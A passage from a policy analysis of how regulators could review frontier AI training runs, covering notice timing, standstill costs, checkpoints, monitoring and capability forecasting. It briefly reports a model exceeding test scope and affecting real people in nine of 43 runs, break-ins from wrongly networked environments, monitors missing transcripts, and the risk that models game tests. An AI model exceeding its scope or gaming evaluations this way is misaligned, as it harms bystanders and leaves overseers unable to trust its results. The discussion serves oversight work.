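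The plan would cover far more than the frontier companies. About 320 A100 chips have a combined rated speed of 10^17 FLOP per second, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The lower limit might help catch developers who split a run between several sites, but it would also cover many data centres that have nothing to do with frontier training. The training threshold is also low. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

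ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a similar approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law, and in November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. A developer whose training run fell under such a ban would have little left to consult regulators about.

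### The case against doing more

The most obvious objection is cost. Belfield replies that developers already hold the information. That is convincing for notification, and Article 52 requires so little that the paperwork must be trivial. Waiting for a review could cost far more. A review as long as the GDPR's maximum of fourteen weeks could take longer than the training run. During the wait, the developer would pay for idle chips and might lose its lead over a competitor in another country.

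Developers also have legitimate secrets. Competitors can infer from dates and compute figures when a model will arrive and how much it cost, and a description of the training data can reveal expensive licensing deals. It can also reveal copyrighted material that the developer had no permission to use, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy. Belfield would let developers publish general statements and give the sensitive details only to the government. For example, a company could say publicly that its security is adequate and tell the government which of RAND's five levels it has reached.

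Belfield adds that the location of a very large cluster is hard to hide because its power supply is visible from satellites. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and developers file through an encrypted platform. Still, an authority that held the training and security plans of every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies, which is a reason for it to collect only what it will use and to protect that information about as well as the developers protect their models.

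Strict rules could also entrench the leading companies. A large developer can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than a newcomer, and may help write the standards the newcomer has to meet. It is reasonable to be wary when the head of a leading developer calls for licensing, as Sam Altman did before the US Senate.

Belfield answers that frontier training is already too expensive for anyone but the largest companies and their partners, so regulating it wouldn't shut out small firms. That depends on the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and ControlAI's plan would require a licence for that run. Belfield assumes the threshold will rise over time. Without regular increases, the rules would reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. The Commission can raise the EU's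 threshold, and its guidelines promised "particular consideration" for companies releasing their first systemic-risk model.

The objections therefore apply much more strongly to some duties than to others. A short notification imposes little burden, reveals little and excludes hardly anyone. A licence could cause all three problems if the authority were slow or set the threshold badly. Prior consultation with a short, fixed standstill would fall in between, and its burden would depend mostly on the length of the wait.

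### Notice, consultation and authorisation compared

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | When the authority hears | What it receives | Must it reply? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of the developer knowing | Compute estimate and method | Only if the developer contests the classification | No express power, but it can restrict the market |
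| US reporting rule (proposed 2024, never final) | 10^26 operations | Quarterly, for runs planned within six months | Planned runs, then answers to questions | No | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Before training | Redacted safety protocol | No | Only through a court |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations | By release, with regular summaries on internal use | Risk framework, reports and summaries | No | No |
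| New York RAISE Act (due January 2027) | 10^26 operations | By release, or within 72 hours of an incident | Risk framework and incident reports | No | No |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Leading models | Up to 30 days before release | Access to the model | No published duty | No, but export controls can block a finished model |
| Belfield's risk assessments (proposal) | Frontier runs | Before training | Argument that the run is acceptably safe | Feedback, possibly from outside assessors | Yes, if regulators later require approval |
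| ControlAI's training licence (proposal) | 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Plans for reducing risks and for shutdown | Yes, with a decision | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Superintelligence and "precursor" traits | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, through a ban |

Only Belfield's risk assessments come close to prior consultation, and they would qualify fully if the authority itself had to respond. ControlAI's licence is a form of authorisation, and the Sanders and Casar bill is mainly a prohibition. Article 52, the Commerce Department's proposal and SB 1047 are forms of notification, because the developer can begin training without hearing back. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require notification before training. The June 2026 order may lead to something like consultation, but only about releasing a model the developer has already trained.

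## When should the notice arrive?

An early notice gives a regulator time to respond, but the plan it describes may still change. A late notice is more accurate, but by then the developer has committed much of the money and has less freedom to change course. Prior consultation needs an earlier notice, because advice is of little use to a developer already halfway through the run. Notification alone can come later, since nobody is waiting for a reply.

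### What the developer knows at each stage

Erben and colleagues used their timeline of a typical training project to compare six points at which a developer could give notice.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notice at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of parameters, the most compute it could use | Very high uncertainty |
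| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | The method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips, working training pipeline | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
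| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use | Late for prevention |
| Completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Exact compute use | Too late for prevention |

They recommend that a developer notify the regulator when it commits resources to a training run. By then the developer has finished its scaling experiments and can estimate its compute with confidence, but it hasn't yet used most of that compute. It can also file the details behind the estimate: the number and type of chips, how efficiently it expects to use them, its shortest and longest expected training times, and a schedule with milestones.

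The study's executive summary gives a somewhat different recommendation. The developer would give the first notice when it settles how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training. It would make a more detailed filing after training and another once it has finalised the model. The extra one or two weeks at the start could double the time a regulator has before the run begins.

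Erben and colleagues chose these dates for the AI Act's notice duty. Giving a regulator time to review a plan and reply is a separate consideration, and it favors an earlier date.

### Estimating compute in advance

Developers can estimate their compute before training with a simple formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

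Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. It gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The simple formula leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require, but this had little effect for Llama because only about 5% of its training used very long texts.

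A developer can also start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, usually between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. On these chips, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days at 40% utilisation, 134 days at 20% and 45 days at 60%. A developer may therefore know its total compute quite well and still be unsure when the run will end.

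The estimate is much rougher a few months earlier. Suppose a developer is still choosing between 300 and 500 billion parameters, and between 10 and 20 trillion tokens. Its run could take from 1.8 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But even the lowest figure is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer already knows it will cross it.

Uncertainty about compute is a weak reason to wait until the developer has committed its resources, because it makes early notice impractical mainly for runs close to the threshold, and the largest runs, which matter most, are far above it. A better reason to wait is that the rest of the plan is also unfinished before then, and a regulator could spend weeks reviewing a design that the developer later abandons.

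### The GDPR's deadlines on a training timeline

An AI regulator with the same deadlines as a data protection authority would have eight weeks to reply, or fourteen for a complex case. If a developer filed 14 days before the planned start, the earliest date in the main recommendation of Erben and colleagues, and didn't have to wait for the answer, an eight-week reply would arrive on day 42 of the run and a fourteen-week reply on day 84.

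| Length of run | Share completed by day 42 | Share completed by day 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (60 days) | 70% | Run finished 24 days earlier |
| 3 months (90 days) | 47% | 93% |
| 4 months (120 days) | 35% | 70% |
| 6 months (180 days) | 23% | 47% |

If the developer uses its compute at an even rate, these are also the shares of compute it will have used by then. A regulator that raised a serious objection on day 42 of a three-month run would be asking the developer to discard or redo almost half of the run. These figures assume that the regulator never pauses the clock while waiting for missing information. If the developer took the full two weeks that Article 52 allows, the notice might not arrive until day 0, and the two replies would come on days 56 and 98.

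Longer runs would leave more time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. In a nine-month run, the developer would have completed about 16% by day 42 and 31% by day 84. But abandoning a nine-month run on a large cluster could waste a great deal of money, even at 16%.

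To get a reply before training starts, the developer would have to file 56 to 98 days ahead. Most of that window falls in the architectural design stage, before the scaling experiments, but the earliest dates are in infrastructure planning. The developer would also need time to act on the reply, and allowing two weeks for this would move the filing date to 70 to 112 days before training starts.

At that point, the developer could describe its security, its reasons for training the model and the broad design. It couldn't yet give the final configuration, and its scaling experiments might still change the architecture. The GDPR's deadlines are therefore too long for a notice filed when the developer commits resources, and a notice filed early enough to allow for them would have to describe an unsettled plan. An AI law would need either a shorter review or more than one filing.

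### What a standstill would cost

A standstill would guarantee that the run started only after the regulator replied or the deadline for replying passed. It adds little expense if the developer is still preparing, because the two periods overlap, but any wait after the cluster is ready is expensive.

Suppose each chip costs $2 an hour, whether or not the developer uses it. The table compares a cluster the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B with one of 100,000 chips, the size Elon Musk's xAI had reached by July 2024. Both developers file the notice 14 days before they plan to start training.

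| Length of standstill | Delay to the run | Cost with 16,384 chips | Cost with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | None | None | None |
| 4 weeks | 14 days | $11 million | $67 million |
| 8 weeks | 42 days | $33 million | $202 million |
| 14 weeks | 84 days | $66 million | $403 million |

The hourly price is an assumption, and a different price would change every figure in proportion. But a 42-day delay before a 90-day run adds 47% to the bill for chips at any hourly price. The table leaves out what the developer might lose by releasing its product later, which could be more than the cost of the chips.

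But the chips needn't stand idle. The developer could use them to test or fine-tune existing models, run small experiments, or serve customers. It could also bring forward another run that the regulator had already reviewed. If this other work recovered three-quarters of the value, the eight-week standstill would cost the owner of the larger cluster about $50 million rather than $202 million. That may be optimistic, since Erben and colleagues note that very large clusters are mainly useful for training. Developers can serve customers more efficiently from smaller sites.

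The law would have to define carefully what the developer may not do during the standstill. If it only prohibited crossing 10^25 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 10^26 could start at once and complete a tenth of it, which would take nine days in a 90-day run. A better rule would prohibit the planned run from its first step, while allowing small experiments whose parameters the developer doesn't carry over into the final model.

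A company that can finance a frontier run could probably bear the cost of a two- to four-week standstill, but fourteen weeks seems hard to justify if the developer files only when it is ready to begin. The EDPS spent six weeks reviewing Europol's plans for its EncroChat models and still couldn't say whether they were lawful, so a short standstill would work only if the regulator had received much of the file before it started.

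### Filing in two stages

A developer could file an outline early and the details shortly before the run starts. The outline would give a range for the compute and cover matters that don't depend on the exact configuration, such as the security of the cluster, the plan for monitoring the run and who has the authority to stop it. The second filing would contain the final figures.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
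| −98 | The developer files the outline |
| −42 | The regulator sends its advice |
| −14 | The developer files the final configuration and explains any changes |
| 0 | The standstill ends and training can start |

The regulator would have eight weeks to review the outline, and the developer would then have four weeks to act on the advice before the final filing. The review of the final filing would take two weeks because the regulator would mainly check for differences from the outline. The developer would lose no time on the cluster unless the regulator found a problem. If the regulator needed the GDPR's six-week extension for the outline, its advice would arrive on day 0, leaving no time for changes, so the law should allow a shorter extension or none.

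This design depends on a clear rule about changes. Without one, a developer could declare a range so wide that no later change would fall outside it, or file a cautious outline and then replace most of it on day −14. A law could limit the range, for instance by capping the highest compute figure at three times the lowest, and restart the longer review if the final plan fell outside the declared range.

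The European Commission already has a rule of this kind for developers that successfully argue that their model poses no systemic risk. They must notify the Commission again if there is a substantial change in the facts behind that decision. Developers could dispute what counts as "substantial", as Europol disputed whether its machine-learning models were a new type of processing. Numerical thresholds would settle some of these disputes, but a weaker monitoring plan is harder to quantify.

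The staged notice in the executive summary of Erben and colleagues has a different purpose, since its later filings would arrive after training, when the developer can report what the model can do. These could usefully follow the two filings described here, but they would come too late to affect the run, so they couldn't replace the outline.

### Quarterly plans

Regulators could also ask for a regular forecast rather than a separate file for each run. A US rule proposed in September 2024 would have required reports due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the next six months (Federal Register, 2024).

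A run planned well ahead would therefore have appeared in a report three to six months before it started. If a company had decided by 15 April to start a run on 1 October, it would have reported the run that day, 169 days ahead, leaving enough time for even a fourteen-week review. A run due to start on 16 October would have fallen just outside the six months covered by the April report, so the company would first have reported it on 15 July, 93 days ahead.

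The first report would have contained little information, however. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the Department of Commerce's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to clarify anything unclear. One round of each could take 51 days, not counting the department's own work. A run first reported 93 days ahead would then be only 42 days away by the time the department had a complete file. A consultation system based on quarterly plans would have to require more information in the first report.

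Quarterly reports would also come too late for runs that companies plan quickly. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June, its next report would be due on 15 July, 44 days after training began. So quarterly reporting needs a backup, such as a separate notice for any run that wasn't in the latest report.

Regular reports make it easier to notice a missing filing. Under the proposed rule, a company that had reported a run but had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so the department could have distinguished a company with no plans from one that had forgotten to file. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time, and that respondents would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is small next to the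 cost of a frontier run.

### Checkpoints during training

A regulator can see test results before training ends. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model, during the run and can test them while training continues. A law could require a report at fixed points, such as when a quarter and then half of the planned compute has been used. In a 90-day run, these would fall at about day 23 and day 45.

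Companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already commit to something similar. They run simpler tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute or the stage of development, and must justify them in its safety framework. If the results cause concern, the company widens the assessment or does a full one.

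Checkpoints would give the regulator evidence that does not exist before the run. For example, a duty to report unexpected behaviour at the next checkpoint could have alerted a regulator to the early signs at OpenAI, if the company had recognised their importance.

A checkpoint review has to be fast. If a regulator took eight weeks to review results from day 23, its reply would arrive on day 79 of a 90-day run. It would be more realistic for the developer and the regulator to agree before training starts which results would require a pause. Erben and colleagues mention a related idea, in which the developer predicts its model's test results in advance and the regulator could impose further conditions if the predictions are wrong.

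The results can also be falsely reassuring. A half-trained model hasn't had its post-training, so it may look less capable than the finished product. Checkpoints can't undo a theft, so they would work best alongside a review of the developer's security before the run.

### Reviewing the developer's whole programme

Much of what a regulator would want to check stays the same from one run to the next. A developer will probably use the same data centres, security team and monitoring tools for several models. A regulator could review these once a year and ask only for a short notice before each run, unless the developer planned something the review hadn't covered.

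The Code of Practice has part of this structure. Companies must reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next twelve months. They must also estimate in the framework when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. But the AI Office has no duty to respond before the next run.

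The Code's deadlines could also mean that the AI Office doesn't see a company's framework until after training starts. A company has up to four weeks after notifying the Commission to confirm its framework, and then five business days to give the AI Office access. If a company with no existing framework gave notice 14 days before its first large run, the AI Office might not see the framework until about 21 days into training. Under a programme review, the company would have to submit the framework before the run.

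With no more than fifteen companies, the regulator would have to complete little more than one yearly review a month. Each review could take the full fourteen weeks without delaying any training run, as long as the previous year's review was still valid. Slow, detailed work, such as inspecting a data centre or interviewing staff, would therefore cause the least delay if it were done in the yearly review.

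Its weakness is that it covers ordinary runs better than unusual ones. A developer might pass its review in January and decide in June to train a model with far more autonomy, or to use a new data centre with weaker security. The developer would then have to recognise that the review didn't cover the new plan, despite having an obvious incentive to decide otherwise. A list of changes that always require a new filing would help. It could include a new training site, a new training method, or a run more than four times larger than any the regulator had reviewed.

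These designs can work together. A yearly review could cover security and organisation, quarterly plans could warn the regulator of coming runs, and a short standstill could give it time to check the final configuration. This would involve more paperwork than a single notice, but much less waiting than a full GDPR review before every run.

### When training has no start date

All of these timelines count from day 0, but some training has no obvious day 0. A developer may keep updating the same model for years, or spend so much on post-training that the original pre-training run becomes a minor part of the total. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules built around scaling up pre-training would lose effectiveness as companies found other ways to improve their models. He also expected more companies to reach the frontier, which would make it harder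 for a regulator to keep track of them informally.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and notifies the European Commission. Every two months it then adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training. None of these additions would reach the EU's threshold on its own, but after a year they total 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the original run. Since the Commission would count the original run and the additions as one model, the developer might not notify it again.

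Reusing a model also shortens planning, because the developer already has an architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments. Erben and colleagues therefore expect much less time between planning and finished training. A duty to file 56 to 98 days ahead might then require notice before the developer had thought of the project. For continuous training, they suggest that a developer should notify when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A developer using 3 × 10^24 FLOP a month, for example, would cross 10^25 in the fourth month, so it would have to notify at the outset if the set period were six months.

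That settles when the first notice should arrive, but not later ones. A law could borrow from Anthropic's safety policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that the policy required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute also counts gains from better training methods, so it tracks ability more closely than the raw number of operations does, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

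In the example above, the developer would reach the time limit before the compute limit. If only raw operations counted, it would need 17 additions, or almost three years, to reach four times its original compute. A six-month limit would require a new filing after the third addition. Such regular filings would resemble Eurojust's repeated consultations about its evidence database, and wouldn't require anyone to decide when one model ends and the next begins.

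The hardest case is a company that builds on a model trained by someone else. Erben and colleagues propose that it notify the regulator once it is reasonably certain that the original training and its own further training will together exceed the threshold. But the company may not know how much compute the original developer used, particularly if the figure was never published. A regulator that had received the original notice could supply the figure, or at least confirm that the model was already above the threshold.

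## What can a regulator judge before the model exists?

Before a training run, a regulator can check how the developer protects its models, who will monitor the run and what would make them stop it. It can also compare the developer's forecasts with results from earlier models, although more specific forecasts are less reliable. But it can learn very little about new dangerous abilities or how the finished model will tend to behave.

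| Part of the filing | What a regulator can do with it before training |
|---|---|
| Security, staffing, monitoring, stopping rules, tests of the previous model | Inspect or test it |
| Forecasts of training loss and benchmark scores | Compare them with earlier results, and score them later |
| New dangerous abilities, the model's dispositions | Check how the developer plans to look for them |

### What already exists

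The developer's data centre, staff and procedures exist before the run, so a regulator can examine them. To check security, it can hire specialists to try to copy a dummy file of model weights out of the cluster. It can also ask who will have access to the real weights, and compare the defences with RAND's five security levels.

An inspector can test a model's isolation by trying to reach an outside website from the environment where the model will run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins that began in environments mistakenly connected to the internet. This test could have revealed the mistake if the inspector had also tested the environments that Anthropic's outside partner built.

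To judge a developer's monitoring, a regulator needs to know how many transcripts (records of what a model did) the monitors cover and how much misbehaviour they catch. A developer can measure the catch rate by mixing examples of known misbehaviour into ordinary transcripts and counting how many its monitors flag. Coverage is easy to overestimate. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but it missed a set in which Claude also had access. It found these in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of them contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

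Other safeguards can fail unnoticed too. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. A regulator should therefore ask when the developer last tested each safeguard and what it found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already provides some of this material, with sections on the security of model weights, isolation during training and the performance of its automated monitoring.

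A stopping rule is useful to a regulator only if it names a test result, a person and a deadline. A promise to pause after "concerning behaviour" commits the developer to almost nothing. A better rule would require the head of safety to stop the run within a day if an intermediate version of the model broke into a particular test network in two of ten attempts. The regulator can also ask about the last time the developer paused development. OpenAI, for example, could describe the pause it announced on 7 August 2026, which affected parts of the development of its upcoming model, Astra. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that internal evaluations had found significant progress in programming and cybersecurity.

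The regulator can also repeat some of the tests the developer ran on its previous model, but it needs to know how the developer scored them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured the dangerous abilities of GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model could have done what it refused to do. A model that completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 20 scores 60% under this rule, but 40% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one, but a regulator that didn't know about it could badly misread a comparison between two developers.

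Old tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's models score so well on its best task-based tests for automated research that the tests can no longer measure further progress. A regulator that relied on these tests would have a poor starting point for judging the next model.

### Forecasting training loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so lower is better. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08. Developers average this over many tokens.

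A simple version of the scaling law for loss is:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates E, a and b from small runs, then extends the curve to the planned run.

To illustrate the actual method with invented numbers, suppose E is 1.70 and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above E.

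| Training compute | Loss | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.50 | Small run |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.34 | Small run |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.21 | Small run |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.11 | Forecast |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.03 | Forecast |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Such forecasts only hold if the developer trains the large model in much the same way as the small ones. Caputo explains that the developer also has to increase compute and data in suitable proportions, because adding much more of one without the other brings diminishing returns.

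A regulator could use the loss forecast as a consistency check. If the loss turned out much lower than predicted, the developer might have used more compute than it declared or found a better training method, and the regulator would want to know which. The regulator couldn't use loss to rank developers, since they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

### From loss to particular abilities

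A regulator wants to know whether the model will be able to break into a power company's network, for example, and loss is a poor guide to that. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which concerns hacking, so a model could become much better at hacking while its loss hardly changes.

Long tasks make the problem worse. A model has to get many steps right in a row, so a modest, steady improvement at each step can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" that takes 32 steps to break into completely. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish 3% of its attempts, a model with a 95% chance would finish 19%, and a model with a 98% chance would finish 52%.

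Real steps vary in difficulty, but AISI's results partly fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to finish. A regulator that asked only whether Opus 4.6 had ever finished would not have learned that it was already getting halfway on average. Developers should therefore report partial progress as well as complete successes.

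Abilities can also change after pre-training, while the pre-training loss stays the same. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

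Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, used smaller models to predict the test scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on a collection of difficult tasks. For individual tasks it was 18 points, so a model forecast to score 40% might easily score 22% or 58%. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases.

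A regulator usually cares about one or two dangerous tasks, so the larger error is the relevant one. Both studies also dealt mainly with short questions, and errors are probably larger for tasks that require a model to plan and act over many hours.

### Surprises in 2026

The largest recent jumps were in hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

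The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success on medium and hard challenges roughly doubled, but on easy ones it more than quadrupled. A developer that expected every score to double would have been about right on the medium and hard challenges but far too low on the easy ones. These figures don't show how wrong OpenAI was, since it may have expected increases of this size.

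Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) came closer to measuring a forecasting error. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Seven months is longer than most large training runs. A regulator that planned its defences around the trend would have expected this ability well after the model had it.

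Asking developers what they intend to build would not solve this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes hacking ability increasingly emerges from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without training aimed at it. If so, a developer could truthfully state in its filing that it did not plan to train a model capable of hacking, and still produce one.

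The clearest warning about Astra came from testing the model. In August, before releasing it, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because its results in preliminary evaluations were so strong. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI then strengthened its security controls and tested its safeguards more heavily, but by then the model already had the abilities that the evaluations measured.

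Anthropic, by contrast, has acted on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in a filing before a planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than anything it had observed in current ones. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to say this, since prospective investors may welcome signs of rapid progress.

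If Anthropic's forecast is too high, the company will have prepared for a danger sooner than necessary. If another developer wrongly forecasts that its model will be harmless, it may train a dangerous model behind weak security. A regulator could therefore accept a rough forecast as a reason to add safeguards, but it should be much more reluctant to accept one as a reason to leave them out.

### Scoring forecasts afterwards

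A regulator could check how accurate a developer's forecasts are through "prediction evaluations", as Erben and colleagues suggest. Before the run, the developer commits to a predicted range for the model's result on each of an agreed set of tests. An independent tester later runs the tests on the model, and the regulator compares the results with the predicted ranges.

The scoring has to discourage both overconfidence and vagueness. If each range should have an 80% chance of containing the result, a standard method gives the developer one penalty point for each percentage point of the range's width, and ten more for each percentage point by which the result falls outside it. The table applies this method to three imaginary forecasts of GPT-6 Astra's score on Irregular's easy challenges. The actual score was 63%.

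| Forecast | Width | Distance from the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 20 | 23 | 250 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40% to 70% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The developer with the widest range could never be wrong, but its penalty is still more than three times that of the developer that made an informative forecast. After several runs, the regulator could also see how much to trust each company's forecasts. If about sixteen of a company's last twenty ranges should have contained the result but only ten did, the regulator would know to treat its next forecasts as too narrow.

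One bad run isn't much evidence, because errors on similar tests tend to be correlated. A developer that underestimates its model on one hacking task will probably underestimate it on the others. Developers can also influence the results, for instance by making little effort to get the best performance out of a model when a low score would match their forecast. Independent testing would help prevent this.

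Prediction evaluations also cover only abilities that already have a test. They work best as a warning, with a checkpoint score above the predicted range being one of the agreed reasons to pause.

### Dispositions

A model's dispositions are how it tends to act, as opposed to what it can do. They include whether it respects limits that its instructions don't spell out. Nobody has a scaling law for this, and Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its risk assessment.

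Dispositions are hard to measure even in a finished model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

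In the other 34 runs, it did not behave this way. If AISI had run the test only five times, and each run had the same 21% chance of such behaviour, it would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A regulator should therefore ask before training how many times a test will be run, even though it can't ask for the results.

Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores may mean only that the model has learned to do well on the test. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

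That is a reason not to ask developers to certify in a filing that a future model will behave well. They could at least describe what is new in their training methods, since evidence from earlier models is less relevant if the developer has changed how it rewards or corrects its models. They could also say who will read the transcripts and how soon.

### What METR could conclude about existing models

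Outside reviewers have found it hard to assess even models that already exist. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the case relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

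METR judged the evidence in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion. By then METR had evaluated the model, and there were no public reports of it automating a key field of research. A regulator reviewing a planned training run would have a similar argument from the developer, but not the later evidence that settled the question.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods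 would detect a higher risk.

The argument that a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm is of little use for the next training run, since it gets weaker with each more capable model. A regulator should ask which parts of a developer's safety case would still hold if the new model were much more capable than expected.

METR has since had far more access. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

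The extra access let METR make more specific findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

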